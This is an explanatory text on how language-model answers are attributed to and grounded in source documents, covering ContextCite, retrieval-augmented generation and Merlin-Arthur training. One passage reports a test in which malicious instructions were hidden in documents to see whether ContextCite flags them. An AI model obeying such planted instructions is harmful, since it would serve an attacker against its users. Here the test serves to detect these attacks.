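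Random deletions can also reveal redundant sentences. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and p is 0.9 if at least one remains and 0.1 if neither does. Deleting either one alone doesn't change p, so each would score zero. With random deletions, the average of ln(p / (1 − p)) is 2.2 when a given sentence remains and 0 when it does not, so an ordinary linear fit gives each sentence a weight of 2.2. With five copies of the fact, only one random deletion in 32 removes them all, so the method could easily miss these sentences.

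Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on questions about encyclopedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. With 32 runs, it matched or outperformed attention weights, gradients, text similarity and deleting one sentence at a time. They also hid malicious instructions in the documents. When an instruction changed the model's answer, ContextCite ranked it as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

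### Selecting passages first, then generating

The same scores can be used to restrict what the model reads. The model first answers from the whole document, ContextCite picks the most influential sentences, and the model answers again from those alone. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. The average F1 score was higher than with the full text when the model read 2 to 16 selected sentences on one dataset and 8 to 128 on the other.

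As with FRESH, the second answer cannot depend on any other part of the document. But the selection depends on the first answer, so it can have the same flaw as explanations that try to justify a given class. If the document contains evidence for both "yes" and "no" and the first answer was "yes", the selection favours the evidence for "yes". The second answer may then look better supported than it is.

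A selector that receives only the question and the documents cannot choose passages to justify an existing answer. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) usually works this way. A retriever searches an archive for passages relevant to the question, and a language model receives them and writes an answer. The user can inspect every passage the model received, but this does not show that the answer came from them.

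### Knowledge stored in the weights

Masking a language model's input does not hide the facts it learned from its training data. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested RAG systems on questions that their documents did not answer. The systems answered from stored knowledge anyway in 0% to 98% of cases, depending on the system and its policy. Only about 2% of all answers were wrong even though the system had retrieved sources.

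In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) found the same fallback. They hid growing shares of a document, choosing the sentences whose removal would mislead the model. The probability of the correct answer fell at first, then rose again once they had hidden nearly everything, because the model fell back on what it remembered.

Rationales for classifiers have the same limit. If a rationale contains the title of a famous film that critics disliked, a pretrained classifier might predict negative sentiment from associations learned in pretraining. The title would then be sufficient for the prediction, although it contains no opinion.

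If ContextCite gives no sentence a high score, the model may have answered from memory. But scores can also be low because the document repeats the same fact many times.

### Merlin and Arthur with documents

Deiseroth and colleagues adapt the Merlin-Arthur game to train models to answer only when the document contains the evidence. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, a later web article about the same project, Parcalabescu gives the example of a buyer who reports a defect by signed letter after 15 working days, when the contract allows only 10. If the document is missing the deadline clause but still includes the requirement for written notice, a model may conclude that the buyer met the conditions. It should instead answer that the document does not settle the question.

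Arthur, the language model, trains on three versions of each document without knowing which one it has received:

- The original document has a weight of 1/4 in the loss, and the target is the correct answer.
- Merlin's version keeps the evidence. It has a weight of 1/2, and the target is again the correct answer.
- Morgana's version removes the evidence. It has a weight of 1/4, and both the correct answer and "Reject" count as targets.

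To build these versions, the method hides one sentence at a time and records how Arthur's probabilities change. Merlin then hides the 60% of sentences whose removal leaves the correct answer most likely, and Morgana hides the 60% whose removal makes a wrong answer most likely. An attention mask hides the tokens, as in iFAM.

The table shows results for Qwen3-4B, the largest of the three models. Completeness and soundness mean the same as for classifiers, but are measured only on questions that Arthur answers correctly from the original document.

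| Dataset | Training | Accuracy | Completeness | Soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD2.0 | standard | 81% | 99% | 84% |
| SQuAD2.0 | Merlin-Arthur | 80% | 95% | 98% |
| HotpotQA | standard | 84% | 99% | 24% |
| HotpotQA | Merlin-Arthur | 86% | 93% | 92% |
| TriviaQA | standard | 62% | 98% | 92% |
| TriviaQA | Merlin-Arthur | 62% | 100% | 85% |

The difference is greatest on HotpotQA, which has no unanswerable questions. Standard fine-tuning therefore rewarded the model for always answering, and soundness fell from 39% to 24%. Merlin-Arthur training needed no human-labelled examples of unanswerable questions to teach the model to decline, but it reduced soundness on TriviaQA.

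### What the grounding score measures

Deiseroth and colleagues use the theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues to calculate, from completeness and soundness, a lower bound on the information the answer takes from the document. They treat every answer as either correct or incorrect, so the maximum is one bit. When completeness and soundness are both 90%, the bound is 0.28 bits.

This assumes that κ and α, which are hard to measure, both equal 1. If κ/α were 2, the bound would be 0.14 bits, and at 6 it would disappear. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that strongly biased data are unlikely in this setting and that Morgana is at least as powerful as Merlin, but they do not measure κ or α. Their reported scores also do not always match the formula. Before fine-tuning, Llama-3.2-1B had 98% completeness and 89% soundness on SQuAD2.0, for which the formula gives 0.47 bits, but the reported score is 0.

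A bigger problem is that the definition of soundness counts a correct answer on Morgana's version as a success even though the evidence is missing. A model that has memorised every answer and ignores the document would reach 100% on both measures, and the formula would attribute a full bit to a document the model never used.

Parcalabescu uses a stricter definition, which requires Arthur to decline to answer on Morgana's version. The memorising model would fail this requirement. A model could still pass if it had memorised the answer and used the document only to determine whether to give it. One way to detect this would be to change the fact in the document and check whether the answer changes.

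The theorem implies that if Morgana overlooks ways to mislead Arthur, the measured soundness is too high, and so is a bound that assumes α = 1. This contradicts Parcalabescu, who also writes that a weak Morgana only makes the score pessimistic.

Parcalabescu reports tests on five question-answering datasets with models of up to 32 billion parameters. When documents lacked sufficient evidence, the models answered wrongly 18 to 20 percentage points less often than with standard training.

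A further test used 100 legal questions about a planned hydrogen pipeline in Germany, 22 of which the case files did not settle. A model with 30 billion parameters recognised 20 of the 22 as unsettled after Merlin-Arthur training and 11 without it. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 16 and Claude Opus 5 recognised 6. Across all 100 questions, the trained model gave 5 wrong verdicts, while Opus 4.8, which had the highest overall accuracy, gave 15. The comparison of the same model with and without the training is the most informative, because a lead of four questions over Opus 4.8 could easily be chance. Each system answered only once, and all the questions concerned one project.

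### Hidden text in later tokens

A language model stores intermediate results for every token it has read in a cache, so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new word. Suppose a document says "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw. She won two Nobel Prizes." The stored results for "She" can contain the information that the person is Curie. If someone hides the first sentence after the model has read both, the model can still recover the name from the stored results for the second.

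Hiding the first sentence completely requires the model to process the second one again without it. The model can reuse its results for text before the hidden passage, because each token can attend only to earlier ones. ContextCite deletes sentences and computes the answer's probability from the shortened text. An attention mask like the one in Merlin-Arthur training also works if it applies in every layer from the hidden token onwards.

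A model can also get deleted information from the earlier part of its own answer. When ContextCite scores the sources for one statement in a longer answer, it leaves the preceding text of the answer in place. Suppose a model writes "The contract sets a deadline of ten days. The notice was therefore late." Deleting the deadline clause from the contract may hardly change the probability of the second sentence, because the first sentence repeats the deadline. The clause then gets a low score for the second sentence, even though that sentence depends on it. Scoring the two sentences together would reduce this problem.

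### Too many subsets to test

A document of 40 sentences has more than a trillion possible selections, so Merlin and Morgana rank sentences by hiding one at a time. This can miss sentences that matter only in combination, such as two statements of the same fact. Parcalabescu reports that the rankings agreed closely with an exhaustive search, which is feasible only for short documents. Ranking single tokens is still slow. For Llama-3.2-1B, creating the masks for tokens added 22 seconds to a training step of about 6 seconds, compared with 3 seconds for sentences.

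ContextCite deletes sentences at random, so it tests combinations of them, but mostly large ones. With 98 sentences, nearly every run keeps between 34 and 64, so the scores provide little evidence about how the model behaves when it reads only two or three. Testing every set of up to three sentences would take 156,947 runs.
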